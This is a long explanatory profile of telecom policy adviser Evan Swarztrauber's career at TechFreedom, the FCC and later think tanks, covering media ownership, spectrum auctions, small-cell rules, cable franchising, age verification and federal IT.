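# Evan Swarztrauber's career: TechFreedom, the FCC, the Foundation for American Innovation and AI policy

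## Who is Evan Swarztrauber, and what was the work at TechFreedom?

Evan Swarztrauber is an American specialist in technology and telecommunications policy. He ran communications for TechFreedom, a Washington think tank, and then advised Brendan Carr and Ajit Pai at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. His staff biography at the Foundation for American Innovation, *Evan Swarztrauber*, lists his later posts as senior vice president at the public affairs agency AxAdvocacy, founder of the consulting firm CorePoint Strategies, and senior fellow at the foundation, a technology policy think tank. He hosted the foundation's podcast, The Dynamist.

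Swarztrauber has worked as an adviser, press contact and interviewer, but never as a commissioner. His career is interesting mostly because, while he was moving between these jobs, some American conservatives who had distrusted nearly all regulation of technology companies came to support antitrust cases against the largest ones. In September 2025 he discussed that change with Nick Solheim, chief executive of the group American Moment, in an episode listed on Play Podcasts (2025), including whether it was a real change of mind or a short-term convenience. His early work barely involved AI, which he took up later.

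### Think tanks, the FCC and spectrum

TechFreedom is a think tank that works out how the law should treat new technology and tries to persuade the people who make the law. Its work between late June and mid-July 2016 gives a fair idea of its daily business. It filed comments with the FCC against proposed privacy rules for broadband, joined other free-market groups in asking Congress to rein in federal agencies, and joined nearly 30 civil liberties groups in a campaign to protect military whistleblowers. It also attacked a New York bill that threatened fines of up to $7,500 over home-sharing, and prepared a panel on internet governance with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

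The comments to the FCC matter most here. A chairman and several other commissioners lead the agency and vote on its rules. Before a major rule change, the FCC normally publishes a proposal and invites written comments, which gives outside groups a chance to influence it. Opponents can challenge the finished rule in court, sometimes successfully. Each commissioner also has a small staff, including policy advisors, who study the issues and meet with outside groups but don't vote.

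Much of the agency's work concerns spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that phones, broadcasters, Wi-Fi routers and satellites use to send signals. Two strong transmitters on the same frequency in the same place will interfere with each other, so the FCC licenses some frequencies to particular users and opens others to any device that meets its technical rules.

### From New York politics to TechFreedom

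Swarztrauber earned an undergraduate degree from George Washington University, worked on political campaigns in New York City, and was a communications staffer in the New York State Assembly. He was Communications Director at TechFreedom by January 2016 and later became Director of Public Affairs.

The Benton Institute's *Commissioner Carr Statement on New Staff Appointment*, a reprint of the FCC announcement of his next post, gives the fullest description of that second job. Swarztrauber managed the communications and outreach teams, represented TechFreedom in "a diverse array of coalitions", and worked on media ownership, video competition and the broadcast incentive auction. He had also co-founded the group's podcast and hosted it from its launch. This account should be read with some caution because it comes from a new employer announcing a hire. Radio & Television Business Report's *Who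 Is The FCC Welcoming As Its Newest Staffers?* and Wireless Estimator's *Swarztrauber, FCC Chairman Pai's new policy advisor, is well-versed on towers* (2019) repeat its wording almost exactly, so they add little independent confirmation.

In its summer 2016 campaigns, TechFreedom signed one letter with Americans for Tax Reform and another with civil liberties advocates. Coalitions that varied need someone who can talk to both groups, but TechFreedom's notices of those campaigns don't identify Swarztrauber as that person.

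TechFreedom began in January 2011. The group says on its *About* page that nobody can design the future in advance, because it emerges from trial and error, and that officials do harm when they try to impose order on it from above. It accepts that new technology will cause real problems, and wants "simple rules for a complex world", meaning rules that address clear harms, can change over time, and leave people free to experiment.

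Berin Szóka, TechFreedom's founder and president, told InsideSources that its staff were "not activists" but lawyers who put analysis ahead of ideology, and likened the group to a public interest law firm. Radio & Television Business Report called it conservative-leaning. According to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, Google lists TechFreedom among the organisations that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team. The same profile cites OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, on the group's close ties to Google and Facebook and their fight against new regulation. That doesn't show that anyone at TechFreedom tailored their arguments to suit donors, but the donors did stand to gain from some of its conclusions.

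### The Tech Policy Podcast

TechFreedom launched the podcast in January 2016, on the day of President Obama's State of the Union address, and promised regular episodes of 10 to 20 minutes. In the first episode, *#1*, Swarztrauber interviewed Szóka about the group's history and why it was starting what it billed as the only podcast devoted to tech policy. In an anniversary post, TechFreedom promised "interviews with attitude" almost daily, on surveillance, broadband, Bitcoin and asteroid mining.

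The podcast did not keep up a daily schedule, but by January 2017 TechFreedom counted 150 episodes in the first year. Episodes also grew longer. The ten listed on TechFreedom's *Tech Policy Podcast* page for 2 February to 16 March 2017 ran from 20 to 43 minutes. Swarztrauber's guests included an exiled Ethiopian blogger's advocate for free speech and a trade association lawyer. The subjects included sales tax on online purchases, warrantless surveillance, connected cars and the judicial record of Neil Gorsuch, then a nominee to the Supreme Court.

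Most guests came from business or free-market groups, but a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union discussed the privacy rights of immigrants. In February 2017, Phillip Berenbroick of Public Knowledge, a group often at odds with TechFreedom on telecom, also came on to discuss how supporters of the Obama-era FCC were reacting to President Trump.

Little of what Swarztrauber argued in his own name in these years is easy to find now. The FCC announcement credits him with articles, but TechFreedom's press statements usually quote Szóka, and the podcast notes mostly give the questions for the guests. One clear exception is the podcast's second episode, where he argued that large companies may dislike regulation but are "in the best place to be able to deal with it", and that the real victims are small firms, such as those hoping to compete with Uber.

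This is an argument about fixed costs. A company with a legal department can absorb a new licensing rule that would put a start-up out of business, so a rule meant to restrain the big firm may end up protecting it. The argument is a good one about rules that apply to everyone, but it is much weaker against rules that bind only large companies, and one of his three main issues was about rules of that kind.

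### Media ownership

Media ownership rules limit how many outlets one company may own. TV Technology's *FCC Approves Review of Broadcast Ownership Rules* describes three that the FCC put under review in September 2025: a limit on television stations in a local market, a similar limit for radio, and a ban on mergers among ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC. Another rule stopped any company's stations from reaching more than 39 percent of US television households, as American Action Forum's *FCC Broadcast and Radio Rules* explains. During Swarztrauber's years at TechFreedom, cross-ownership rules dating from the 1970s also restricted common ownership of newspapers, radio and television in the same area. Such limits are meant to promote competition, attention to local needs, and a diversity of viewpoints.

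TechFreedom wanted the cross-ownership rules repealed. In October 2017 Pai, by then FCC chairman, released a draft order to eliminate them, and Fortune's *FCC Plans a Huge Vote on Landmark Media Ownership Rules* (2017) reported that the November vote would also loosen limits on owning several television stations in one market. In TechFreedom's *FCC to Update Media Ownership Regulations in November* (2017), Szóka argued that technology had outpaced the rules at least fifteen years earlier. He noted that The New York Times had called them outdated in 2003 and that Republicans were not the only ones who had called for reform.

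Swarztrauber had covered the subject three days before the draft appeared, in TechFreedom's episode *#201* (2017). According to the episode notes, "media" essentially meant television, radio and newspapers in 1975, but the market was now full of streaming, podcasts and social media. The question in the notes is whether the old rules still prevent consolidation and protect diverse viewpoints, or merely handicap traditional media. It's a fair question, but the guest was Jerianne Timmerman, a senior lawyer at the National Association of Broadcasters, whose members the rules restrict.

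The argument is right that the market has changed. American Action Forum cites figures for August 2025 that give broadcasting just over 16 percent of television viewing time and streaming more than 46 percent. But viewing time doesn't settle the question about viewpoints. A town may have every streaming service but only one newsroom that covers the city council, and if that newsroom's owner also buys the local newspaper, the loss won't appear in national audience figures. This kind of harm is slow and hard to prove, so a preference for rules against "clear harms" will tend to miss it. The argument about small firms doesn't help either, because an ownership cap doesn't restrict a small station owner until it has grown large.

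The dispute continued long after Swarztrauber left TechFreedom. By August 2026 the FCC had repealed the 39 percent national cap. In *Spectrum, Stations, and Servers* (2026), S&P Global expected legal challenges and possibly a wave of mergers among local broadcasters.

### Video competition

"Video competition" covers the rivalry among cable, satellite, broadcast and internet television, and the rules that shape it. The most heated dispute in 2016 was over set-top boxes, which cable and satellite customers typically lease from their providers. The FCC proposed requiring providers to separate their programming from their equipment, so that outside developers could build rival boxes and apps to display it. Customers could then choose a device separately from their TV service.

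TechFreedom opposed the plan and preferred an alternative from an FCC advisory committee, under which every provider would offer its channels through its own app and customers could watch on hardware they already had. TechFreedom argued that the FCC's approach would create privacy and piracy problems and would prolong the use of the set-top box, even though the plan was aimed at the box. Szóka also argued that the plan went beyond the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required the FCC to ensure a supply of independent "devices" and "equipment".

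The two plans differ over who controls the interface. Provider apps let customers avoid the rental fee, but the cable company still decides how its channels appear and how easily viewers can search across them and other services. Outside developers would have competed on those features. TechFreedom in effect replied that the industry was already moving to apps on its own, so the FCC had little left to fix.

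In February 2017, Swarztrauber covered Next-Gen TV, a standard that would let stations send ultra-high-definition pictures over the air for free. Two experts from the National Association of Broadcasters explained the standard, and the notes listed questions about whether the FCC would approve it and how it would affect competition.

### The broadcast incentive auction

The third issue was moving spectrum from television to mobile phones. Demand for mobile data was growing fast, while more Americans were watching television by cable or internet. Yet television stations held licences for frequencies that carry well over long distances and through walls, which wireless carriers badly wanted. The FCC paid stations to give up their licences rather than trying to take them back.

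The auction had two linked parts. In the first, the FCC offered stations a price for their frequencies and lowered it round by round, and each station dropped out once the offer fell below what it would accept. In the second, wireless carriers bid up the price of the cleared frequencies. Their bids had to cover the payments to stations and certain other costs. If they fell short, the FCC cleared less spectrum and ran the process again. Stations that stayed on the air often had to move to new channels so that the cleared frequencies formed one continuous block.

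That last step worried broadcasters. Ryan Radia of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was the podcast's guest on the subject in spring 2016, a month after the auction opened. TechFreedom's notes described both the need for mobile spectrum and the fear that stations that kept broadcasting would bear excessive burdens. Bidding is voluntary, but a station that doesn't take part may still have to change its equipment.

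Swarztrauber had covered the basics in TechFreedom's *#38* with Brent Skorup, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. They discussed the older practice of awarding licences through what critics called beauty contests, in which regulators picked the applicant they thought would serve the public best, and asked whether incentive auctions were an improvement. Auctions have an obvious appeal for a group suspicious of top-down decisions because prices determine who gets the licences, though the FCC still had to decide which frequencies to clear and how to rearrange the remaining stations.

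The auction ended in March 2017, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Incentive Auctions and Spectrum Thoughts* (2018).

### An early episode on AI

Swarztrauber discussed AI in TechFreedom's *#202*, a 32-minute episode dated 30 October 2017. His guests were Elizabeth Hudson, a machine learning scientist at the industrial robotics company Symbotic, and Austin Carson, TechFreedom's executive director. The episode notes describe AI as already improving life and able to do far more, and criticize headlines for dwelling on lost jobs and the end of the world. The notes include questions about whether films like *Terminator* were to blame or policymakers had failed to talk honestly about the disruption ahead, what listeners could expect in the coming years, and whether any single definition of AI would satisfy everyone.

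This is TechFreedom's usual optimism about technology, applied to a new case. The notes don't propose or oppose any law, and they don't record any position of Swarztrauber's own. Within about ten weeks he had left for Carr's office. *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2018), issued on 9 January, lists him as the press contact.

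## What did Swarztrauber do at the FCC?

Swarztrauber worked at the FCC as a policy advisor in the offices of two Republicans who wanted fewer rules for the communications industry. He first worked for Brendan Carr, who had been a commissioner for less than four months. The FCC's *Headlines* archive lists Carr's notice of a new staff appointment under Monday, 4 December 2017, which fits the Radio & Television Business Report's account that it went out late on a Monday.

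Swarztrauber's second FCC job was as policy adviser to Chairman Ajit Pai. It began on 30 September 2019, according to John Eggerton's *Swarztrauber Takes Over as Pai Policy Adviser*. He replaced Nathan Leamer, who had a similar background. The Benton Institute's *FCC Chairman Ajit Pai Announces Staff Appointments* describes Leamer as a former outreach manager at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. To replace Swarztrauber, Carr chose Ben Arden, a manager from the FCC's Media Bureau, as Next TV reported in *FCC's Carr Names Acting Media Advisor*.

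Swarztrauber probably left the FCC by 20 January 2021, after about three years there. He was still on the staff list that accompanied the FCC's *To Safe and Secure Holidays... and Networks* in December 2020. By then Pai had announced plans to leave on 20 January, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Pai Announces Intent to Depart FCC on Inauguration Day*, and a chairman's personal staff normally leaves when the chairman does.

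### How much credit can an advisor take?

When Swarztrauber changed offices, Carr praised his work on media modernization, cable franchise reform, wireless infrastructure and workforce development. Carr also credited him with a "knack for communicating complex and technical issues" and with building support among different groups. RBR's *Pai Appoints Swarztrauber To Policy Advisor Position* includes Carr's full statement.

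This is a departing boss's compliment, and it doesn't describe what Swarztrauber did on any of the four. The agency's bureaus draft most orders, and the chairman decides which ones come to a vote. Michael O'Rielly, another Republican commissioner at the time, had only five paid employees, three of them legal advisors, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). Everyone helps with everything in an office that small, but the legal advisors still divide up the legal work. Will Adams was the legal advisor for wireless issues in Carr's office, and Carr announced his hiring in the FCC's *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr on New Staff Appointments* (2017). (The printed year must be an error for 2018, because Carr didn't join the commission until August 2017.) Swarztrauber handled media, and his part in the wireless work was likely mostly explaining it and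 winning support for it.

In an email to Eggerton, Swarztrauber said he was proud to have played "a small role" in what Carr had accomplished, and he singled out the 5G infrastructure reforms and a telehealth program.

### Media modernization

In 2017 Pai began a review of the FCC's media rules to find ones that no longer served a purpose. Many of the resulting changes were administrative, and few people objected to them. During Swarztrauber's time with Carr, the FCC stopped requiring broadcasters to display their licences on the wall and to file paper copies of certain contracts.

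Children's television was more contentious. Under the old rules, a station generally had to air an average of three hours of children's educational programs a week, in regular weekly slots of at least half an hour. In July 2019 the FCC let stations meet part of the requirement with specials and short segments, and move some of the programs to their secondary digital channels. Broadcasters argued that children now had cable channels and streaming, but critics worried about families who couldn't afford either. The two Democratic commissioners opposed the order. O'Rielly led this work for the FCC, so any help Swarztrauber gave Carr on it was peripheral.

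The FCC made its best-known media decision of the period in November 2017, when it voted to repeal or loosen its main broadcast ownership rules. Swarztrauber arrived a few weeks later, so he can't have helped bring about the change TechFreedom wanted from inside the agency.

In September 2019 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia threw out the changes, ruling that the FCC hadn't properly considered their effect on ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in April 2021 and restored the changes. The law firm Perkins Coie considered the decision significant for administrative law as well as for television. The justices held that the FCC had made a reasonable judgement on thin evidence. They did not decide whether the looser rules were good for local news or minority ownership.

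### Cable franchise reform

Cable franchising fits Swarztrauber's job title much better. A cable company needs a local government's permission to run wires along public streets. In return, the local government may charge a franchise fee, which federal law caps at 5 percent of the company's revenue from cable service. Many local governments also asked for benefits in kind, such as free cable service for schools or support for community channels.

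The dispute was over whether those benefits count towards the cap. Suppose that 5 percent of a company's cable revenue in a town is $1 million, and that the town also receives free services worth $100,000. The town can have both if the services are separate from the fee, but if they count as part of it, the town must accept $900,000 in cash or give up the services. In August 2019 the FCC ruled that most of these benefits count, with exceptions that included the capital costs of community channels. It also barred local governments from using their power over cable to regulate or charge for broadband that runs over the same wires.

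Cities and community broadcasters objected strongly. They expected towns short of money to keep the cash and give up the local channels. The FCC answered that Congress had set a cap, that local governments were getting around it, and that cable customers would eventually pay the cost.

Eugene, Oregon, which had imposed its own fee on broadband, was among those that sued. In May 2021 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati mostly sided with the FCC. But where the FCC had valued the services at market value, the court said towns need only count the cable company's cost of providing them. One more free connection to a school may cost the company very little, so the ruling made the order much less painful for the towns, although they still lost on broadband.

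### Wireless infrastructure

Carr led the FCC's work on wireless infrastructure, the area where the rules changed most. Early plans for 5G relied heavily on small cells, compact antennas that carriers fix to lampposts, utility poles and buildings. Some 5G frequencies carry a lot of data but don't travel far, so a carrier may need several small cells where one tall tower would once have been enough. The permitting rules had developed around tall towers, and carriers complained that they had to go through much the same process, with similar delays and fees, for an antenna the size of a backpack.

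The FCC responded with two orders in 2018. In March it exempted most small cells from federal environmental and historic preservation reviews. Tribal nations and environmental groups sued, and in August 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the exemption. The FCC had reasoned that each small cell does little harm, but the judges found that it hadn't adequately considered the effects of carriers installing hundreds of thousands of them, often with new construction. Their objection seems fair, because the FCC had argued for acting quickly on the grounds that the country needed so many.

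In September 2018 the FCC gave local governments 60 days to decide on a small cell on an existing structure and 90 days for one that needed a new structure. It also limited their fees to a reasonable approximation of their costs, and presumed that $270 a year per small cell was fair. The FCC expected this to save carriers about $2 billion, some of which they could spend on building networks in places that would otherwise get them later.

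Cities replied that they owned many of the poles and should be able to charge rent for them like any other landlord. Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democratic commissioner, pointed out that nothing obliged the carriers to spend their savings in rural areas. I think the rural argument is the weakest part of the FCC's case, since a company that saves money in New York will still build where it expects to earn the most. The FCC's argument about the fees was stronger. A carrier that wants to serve a street has to use that street, and a city that controls access to it can charge far more than its costs.

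In August 2020 a federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the deadlines and the fee limits, with one judge dissenting on the fees. The court struck down part of the FCC's restrictions on city rules about how small cells look.

Swarztrauber worked for Carr on speeding up the deployment of 5G, according to the notes for *Prodigal Son Returns*, an episode of his old TechFreedom podcast on which he was a guest.

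### Workforce development and telehealth

In 2018 and 2019 there weren't enough workers to climb towers. Carriers preparing for 5G needed the same crews as television stations moving to new channels after the incentive auction. The FCC licenses radio services but doesn't run training programs or enforce workplace safety law, so there was no major rule to change and little for a court to review. Carr mostly used speeches and visits to promote community college courses and apprenticeships. He had addressed a workshop on the wireless workforce on 28 November 2017, six days before announcing that Swarztrauber would join his office, so his interest in the issue predated Swarztrauber's arrival.

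In his September 2019 email, Swarztrauber wrote of "standing up a new telehealth program for low-income Americans". This was almost certainly the Connected Care Pilot, another of Carr's projects, which aimed to help patients receive care at home over a broadband connection. The plan was to spend $100 million from the Universal Service Fund over three years, mainly on connections for low-income patients and veterans. Phone companies pay into the fund and usually recover their contributions from customers. "Standing up" somewhat overstated the program's progress, because it was still a proposal. The FCC had asked for comments on it that July and didn't adopt it until spring 2020.

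A second, larger program came out of the pandemic. In *Remarks of FCC Chairman Ajit Pai to the Free State Foundation*, Pai (2021) said that Congress provided $200 million for telehealth in March 2020 and that the FCC had committed all of it by 8 July, through 539 approved applications. Swarztrauber was in Pai's office by then, but Pai credited staff from across the agency for the speed and named no advisor other than the chief of staff.

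### Tower sites and the FCC podcast

Todd Schlekeway, head of the National Association of Tower Erectors (NATE), told Wireless Estimator that Swarztrauber had "prioritized visiting tower sites" and had spent time with member companies around the country. In February 2019, Swarztrauber attended the association's conference with Pai and Carr, where tower workers and company owners described the problems they faced in building 5G networks. He also toured a factory in Euless, Texas, owned by the network equipment maker CommScope.

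These visits probably made him better at the job, since watching a crew wait for a permit can change how someone sees permit rules. They also gave the tower builders a good deal of his attention, and the association's 910 member companies stood to gain from rules that got more antennas built sooner. The association's praise is good evidence that he turned up and listened, but it doesn't show whether he listened as carefully to the city officials on the other side.

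The FCC (2018) launched its official podcast, *More Than Seven Dirty Words*, on 27 August 2018 with Swarztrauber as host, and promised to "maybe even do the impossible: make telecom interesting". The title refers to a George Carlin comedy routine that led to a Supreme Court case about indecency on the radio. Engadget's *FCC hopes to 'make telecom interesting' with a new podcast* (2018) mocked the agency for trying to seem hip while out of tune with the public. The first full episode covered the FCC's part in Puerto Rico's recovery.

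The FCC's *More than Seven Dirty Words* page describes episodes 7 to 16, which ran from 17 to 38 minutes and covered practical topics. In one, two officials explained why viewers with an antenna should rescan their televisions as stations changed channels. In another, Swarztrauber asked the head of the National Wireless Safety Alliance how the industry came to adopt national standards after too many climbers had been hurt or killed. Others dealt with pirate radio, rural broadband subsidies and a Santa Barbara station's response to wildfires.

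In seven of those ten episodes the guests were current or former FCC officials, and in the other three they came from broadcasting or the tower industry. None came from a consumer group or from a city that was fighting the FCC in court. The range of guests was narrower than on TechFreedom's podcast, which had at least sometimes invited people who disagreed with TechFreedom, though nobody should expect an agency to broadcast its opponents every week.

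### Pai's philosophy and the second job

Swarztrauber's duties under Pai are less clear. By late 2020, another member of Pai's staff was media advisor, a post that the FCC says helps lead its work on cable, broadcast television and radio, and others covered wireless and wireline. Swarztrauber's title was just "policy advisor", and his entry on the staff list mentions the podcast but no particular subject. Given his and Leamer's backgrounds, outreach was probably a large part of the job.

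Pai's general approach is much better documented. A biography filed with the U.S. House of Representatives lists Pai's principles, beginning with the claim that "Consumers benefit most from competition, not preemptive regulation." Pai used "preemptive regulation" to mean rules that forbid conduct before anyone has shown that it does harm. The obvious example is net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC voted to repeal those rules ten days after Carr announced Swarztrauber's appointment. Providers would instead have to disclose their practices, and other agencies could act against abuses afterwards. Next TV's *Ajit Pai Exits FCC* noted that Democrats opposed both the repeal and the looser media ownership rules.

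This was close to what Swarztrauber had heard and said at TechFreedom. In the 2021 speech, Pai asked whether a new rule might cost too much for small firms "that lack an army of attorneys and accountants", which is nearly the same argument Swarztrauber had made on the podcast in 2016. He probably didn't have to change his mind about much to work at the FCC.

The principle fits some of the work better than the rest. Dropping a paperwork rule is plainly deregulation. The small cell and franchise orders freed companies from local demands, but through detailed federal rules that limited what thousands of local governments could charge and, for small cells, set how fast they had to decide. Someone who distrusts distant officials setting prices might have hesitated over the $270. The best defence is that a city has sole control of its streets, so competition can't hold down its fees. That's a reasonable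 argument, but critics of broadband companies make the same one about places with only one provider, and Pai was much less willing to accept it there.

Pai also said in that speech that the FCC had "substantially prevailed in court on pretty much every case of significance". This was too generous, because the small cell exemption had failed in court and the Supreme Court had not yet reinstated the ownership changes. On 1 October 2019, Swarztrauber's second day in the chairman's office, a federal appeals court upheld most of the net neutrality repeal but rejected the FCC's attempt to stop states from passing their own net neutrality laws.

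## What did Swarztrauber do after leaving the FCC?

Swarztrauber held several jobs after leaving the FCC in 2021, some at the same time. He worked at AxAdvocacy at some point before founding CorePoint Strategies in 2025. In November 2022 he was a senior adviser at Lincoln Network, which was later renamed the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). He later became a senior fellow there. By May 2026 he was also a senior fellow at another think tank, the Digital Progress Institute (DPI).

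### FAI and DPI

FAI works on technology and government from the political right. Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* (2025), which is hostile to FAI's work on age verification, calls the group right-leaning and close to the Trump White House. They have at least one clear connection in Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology officer, who used to sit on FAI's board, according to the newsletter *a new idea to protect kids online* (2025). FAI publishes much of Swarztrauber's work under its Technology and Statecraft program, which Joshua Levine directs, according to George Mason University's *Joshua Levine*. Swarztrauber's most regular co-author was Luke Hogg, FAI's director of technology policy.

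DPI is a non-profit that aims for "bipartisan, incremental progress" in technology and telecom policy. Nick Degani co-founded it in 2021 and is its chief strategist. He spent almost fourteen years at the FCC, four of them as Pai's senior counsel, and oversaw the agency's work on the net neutrality repeal, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Nicholas Degani*. DPI's president is Joel Thayer, a lawyer who once clerked for Pai. Thayer is also a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, according to ProMarket's *Joel Thayer*. Both leaders come from Republican policy circles, so "bipartisan" probably describes the deals DPI wants better than its leadership.

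Sources conflict on Swarztrauber's position at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI lists him as a senior fellow on broadband and telecom who hosts The Dynamist. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site that published him in December 2025, calls him a non-resident senior fellow. These titles are compatible, since a non-resident fellow usually writes for a think tank without working there full time. But the launch notice for The Center Edge, his podcast for DPI, mentions FAI only as the place where he "previously hosted" The Dynamist. He most likely gave up the podcast, and perhaps the fellowship, between December 2025 and May 2026, which would make FAI's profile out of date.

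### Fellow, consultant and host

Swarztrauber was a think tank fellow, a consultant and a podcast host at the same time, first while at FAI in 2025 and again at DPI in 2026. The combination isn't unusual in Washington. Degani, for example, has his own consulting firm, Reticulated Strategies, alongside his job at DPI.

A consultant could publish a client's argument under a think tank's name, and outsiders can't easily check for this. American law generally requires firms that lobby federal officials above certain thresholds to register and name their clients, but it doesn't require this of firms that only give advice. Swarztrauber's FAI profile and podcast biography both mention CorePoint, but neither lists any clients. He does name the podcast's sponsor, DPI, on the show.

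None of this is evidence that a client or sponsor shaped anything he wrote. TechFreedom wanted looser media ownership rules while he worked there, about eight years before CorePoint existed, which is some evidence against such influence on that issue. Readers would still benefit from knowing whether any broadcasters, carriers or software companies pay him.

### Spectrum auctions

In late 2022, the FCC's authority to auction spectrum was about to expire. Swarztrauber and Hogg wrote in Next TV's *Congress Must Provide Clarity on America’s Wireless Future* that Congress would almost certainly renew it within months, but they were concerned about the terms. Renewals had normally lasted ten years, and the two saw a case for a much shorter one, such as two years, while Congress worked out how to divide spectrum between federal and commercial users.

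The hardest dispute was over the lower 3 GHz band, 350 megahertz that wireless carriers wanted for 5G and the Pentagon used for radar. A defense official had warned that clearing the whole band would cost billions of dollars and take decades. Swarztrauber and Hogg preferred the compromise in the Spectrum Innovation Act as two House Democrats first introduced it. The bill would open at least 200 megahertz to non-federal users, give the Pentagon money to share or leave parts of the band, and let a decision on the other 150 wait. The only change they wanted was to remove a provision that stopped the FCC from auctioning spectrum outside the 200.

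It was a reasonable compromise, but their forecast was badly wrong. The authority lapsed in March 2023. In January 2025, Gillen (2025), testifying for the wireless industry, told a House committee that the country had lost "two critical years". Congress restored the authority that July but kept the lower 3 GHz band out of the auctions it ordered, so even the compromise would have required more of the Pentagon than Congress did. A two-year renewal might not have helped much, because it would have expired while the same argument was still going on.

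### Deleting FCC rules

In a 2025 proceeding called "Delete, Delete, Delete", Carr, by then the FCC's chairman, asked the public which of the agency's rules to scrap. Swarztrauber and Hogg replied that April with the Foundation for American Innovation's *Eliminating Regulatory Burdens at the FCC* (2025), which quotes Carr approvingly three times.

Some of their targets involved the Universal Service Fund. One of its programs, E-Rate, helps schools and libraries pay for internet access, and in 2024 the FCC extended it to Wi-Fi hotspots that students could use elsewhere. Swarztrauber and Hogg argued that the law was meant for classrooms and libraries, that the fund's charge on phone bills had already reached nearly 37 percent, and that the hotspots could give children unsupervised access to social media. They also wanted to drop or relax the rule that a company must first qualify as an "eligible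 telecommunications carrier". They blamed that process, in which state regulators have a role, for keeping many broadband providers out of the subsidy programs.

On infrastructure, they asked the FCC to require environmental and historic preservation reviews for fewer projects. An earlier attempt to do this had failed in court in 2019. They also opposed requiring broadcasters, satellite companies and broadband providers to report outages during disasters, because they saw little evidence that voluntary reporting was missing much.

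The boldest request was to delete the 39 percent national cap, the local television limit and every limit on radio ownership. Swarztrauber and Hogg argued that broadcasters now have to compete with technology companies for advertising and sports rights, and are too small to do so. They put the combined market value of broadcast television at about $40 billion, compared with $2 trillion for Google alone. They said larger groups could afford to keep local newsrooms open.

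The figures are good evidence that broadcasters are in trouble, but much weaker evidence that mergers would pay for more local reporting. The filing cites recent layoffs at local stations owned by Scripps, Tegna, Nexstar and Gray, but these companies are already among the country's largest station groups, and their size didn't prevent the layoffs.

Swarztrauber and Hogg also wanted to end, as far as possible, cable companies' older duties to carry community channels and to set aside capacity that outside programmers can rent. They pointed out that anyone can now put video online at almost no cost. That is true of distribution, but someone still has to pay for cameras and crews to film events such as council meetings.

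### Gail Slater and the case against Big Tech

Two months before he asked the FCC to let broadcasters grow, Swarztrauber organised a letter in favour of restraining much larger companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter in Support of Gail Slater's Nomination* (2025) urged the Senate to confirm Slater as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He was the first of fourteen signatories, who included Ryan Walker of Heritage Action, a conservative lobbying group, and Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies and has worked closely with Democrats. Nathan Leamer, whom Swarztrauber had replaced in Pai's office, also signed.

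The letter praised Slater's decade as an antitrust lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission and her record of working with both parties. It also supported the cases she would inherit. In 2024 a judge had ruled that Google illegally monopolised online search. A second case, over Google's advertising technology, was awaiting a decision, and a third alleged that Apple used its control over apps to overcharge developers and suppress competition. The signatories added that domestic competition would help the United States stay ahead of China in AI.

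This can be reconciled with TechFreedom's outlook. People who dislike "preemptive" rules generally say they want companies punished for conduct that a court has found harmful, which an antitrust case can do. But the letter went somewhat further by describing Apple's alleged conduct as fact while that case was still being fought. In both the letter and the later FCC filing, Swarztrauber treated the big technology companies as the ones with real market power, which made television groups look like small competitors in need of help.

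The Senate confirmed Slater with votes from both parties, according to the Article 3 Project's *A3P Statement on Gail Slater’s Confirmation to Lead Antitrust Division of DOJ*. The group had run its own campaign for her, and nothing suggests that Swarztrauber's letter changed any senator's vote.

### Age checks online

Eight days after the Slater letter, FAI published *On the Internet, No One Knows You're a Dog* (2025), a paper by Hogg and Swarztrauber about a problem with checking ages online. A website that has to keep children out must find out how old its visitors are, and the simplest way is to ask everyone for identification. Each visitor would then have to give a copy of their driver's licence to many companies, any of which could lose it.

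Hogg and Swarztrauber proposed checking age on the device instead. The phone's operating system or app store would check once whether the owner was an adult, then tell each app only whether the owner was over or under 18. Some cryptographic methods can help by letting people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth.

According to the newsletter, they also argued that a duty on every operating system would be easier to defend in court because it would be content-neutral, applying whatever a website published. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. According to its summary, the paper does not call for new mandates "per se", but Techdirt reported that Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator in New York, had cited it in support of a statewide age-verification law.

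Techdirt based its criticism on work by the security researcher Steve Bellovin, who accepts the mathematics but doubts that the system would stay private in practice. Someone still has to check the original document, and a regulated company will probably have to keep records for auditors. Adults can lend their credentials to children, and preventing this means tying each credential more closely to a person, which makes that person easier to track. People without suitable identification may lose access.

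Doing the check on the device reduces one of these problems, because far fewer companies would handle the documents. It doesn't remove the first check, and it would give Apple and Google more control just after Swarztrauber had signed a letter complaining about Apple's "gatekeeper power". Apple doesn't seem to want that role, though. According to the newsletter, it helped defeat a similar provision in Louisiana.

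### Federal computer systems

Late in 2025, Swarztrauber turned to the government's own technology in *The Feds Have a $100 Billion IT Problem*, an episode of The Dynamist (Hogg, Swarztrauber and Lips, 2025). The episode starts from the fact that about 80 percent of federal IT spending goes to running and maintaining existing systems, some of them more than 50 years old.

Two weeks later, in *The $100 Billion Question Nobody’s Asking*, Swarztrauber and Hogg (2025) blamed the companies that sell the software as well as the agencies that buy it. Their main example was the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had spent $16 billion on new electronic health records and still couldn't reliably schedule appointments. Some projections put the cost as high as $50 billion. They argued that agencies are so afraid of risk that they stay with established suppliers such as Oracle and SAP, which then have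 little reason to improve.

In *To fix federal IT, we need the Technology Modernization Fund*, Swarztrauber called on Congress to renew the fund, partly so that agencies could adopt AI. The fund gives agencies money up front to replace old systems. He cited an 80 percent success rate for the program, against 13 percent for large government projects run in the traditional way. The gap is impressive, but it probably overstates the fund's advantage, because the fund can choose the proposals most likely to work and doesn't have to take on the largest and most troubled systems.

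### The Center Edge and the Carr interview

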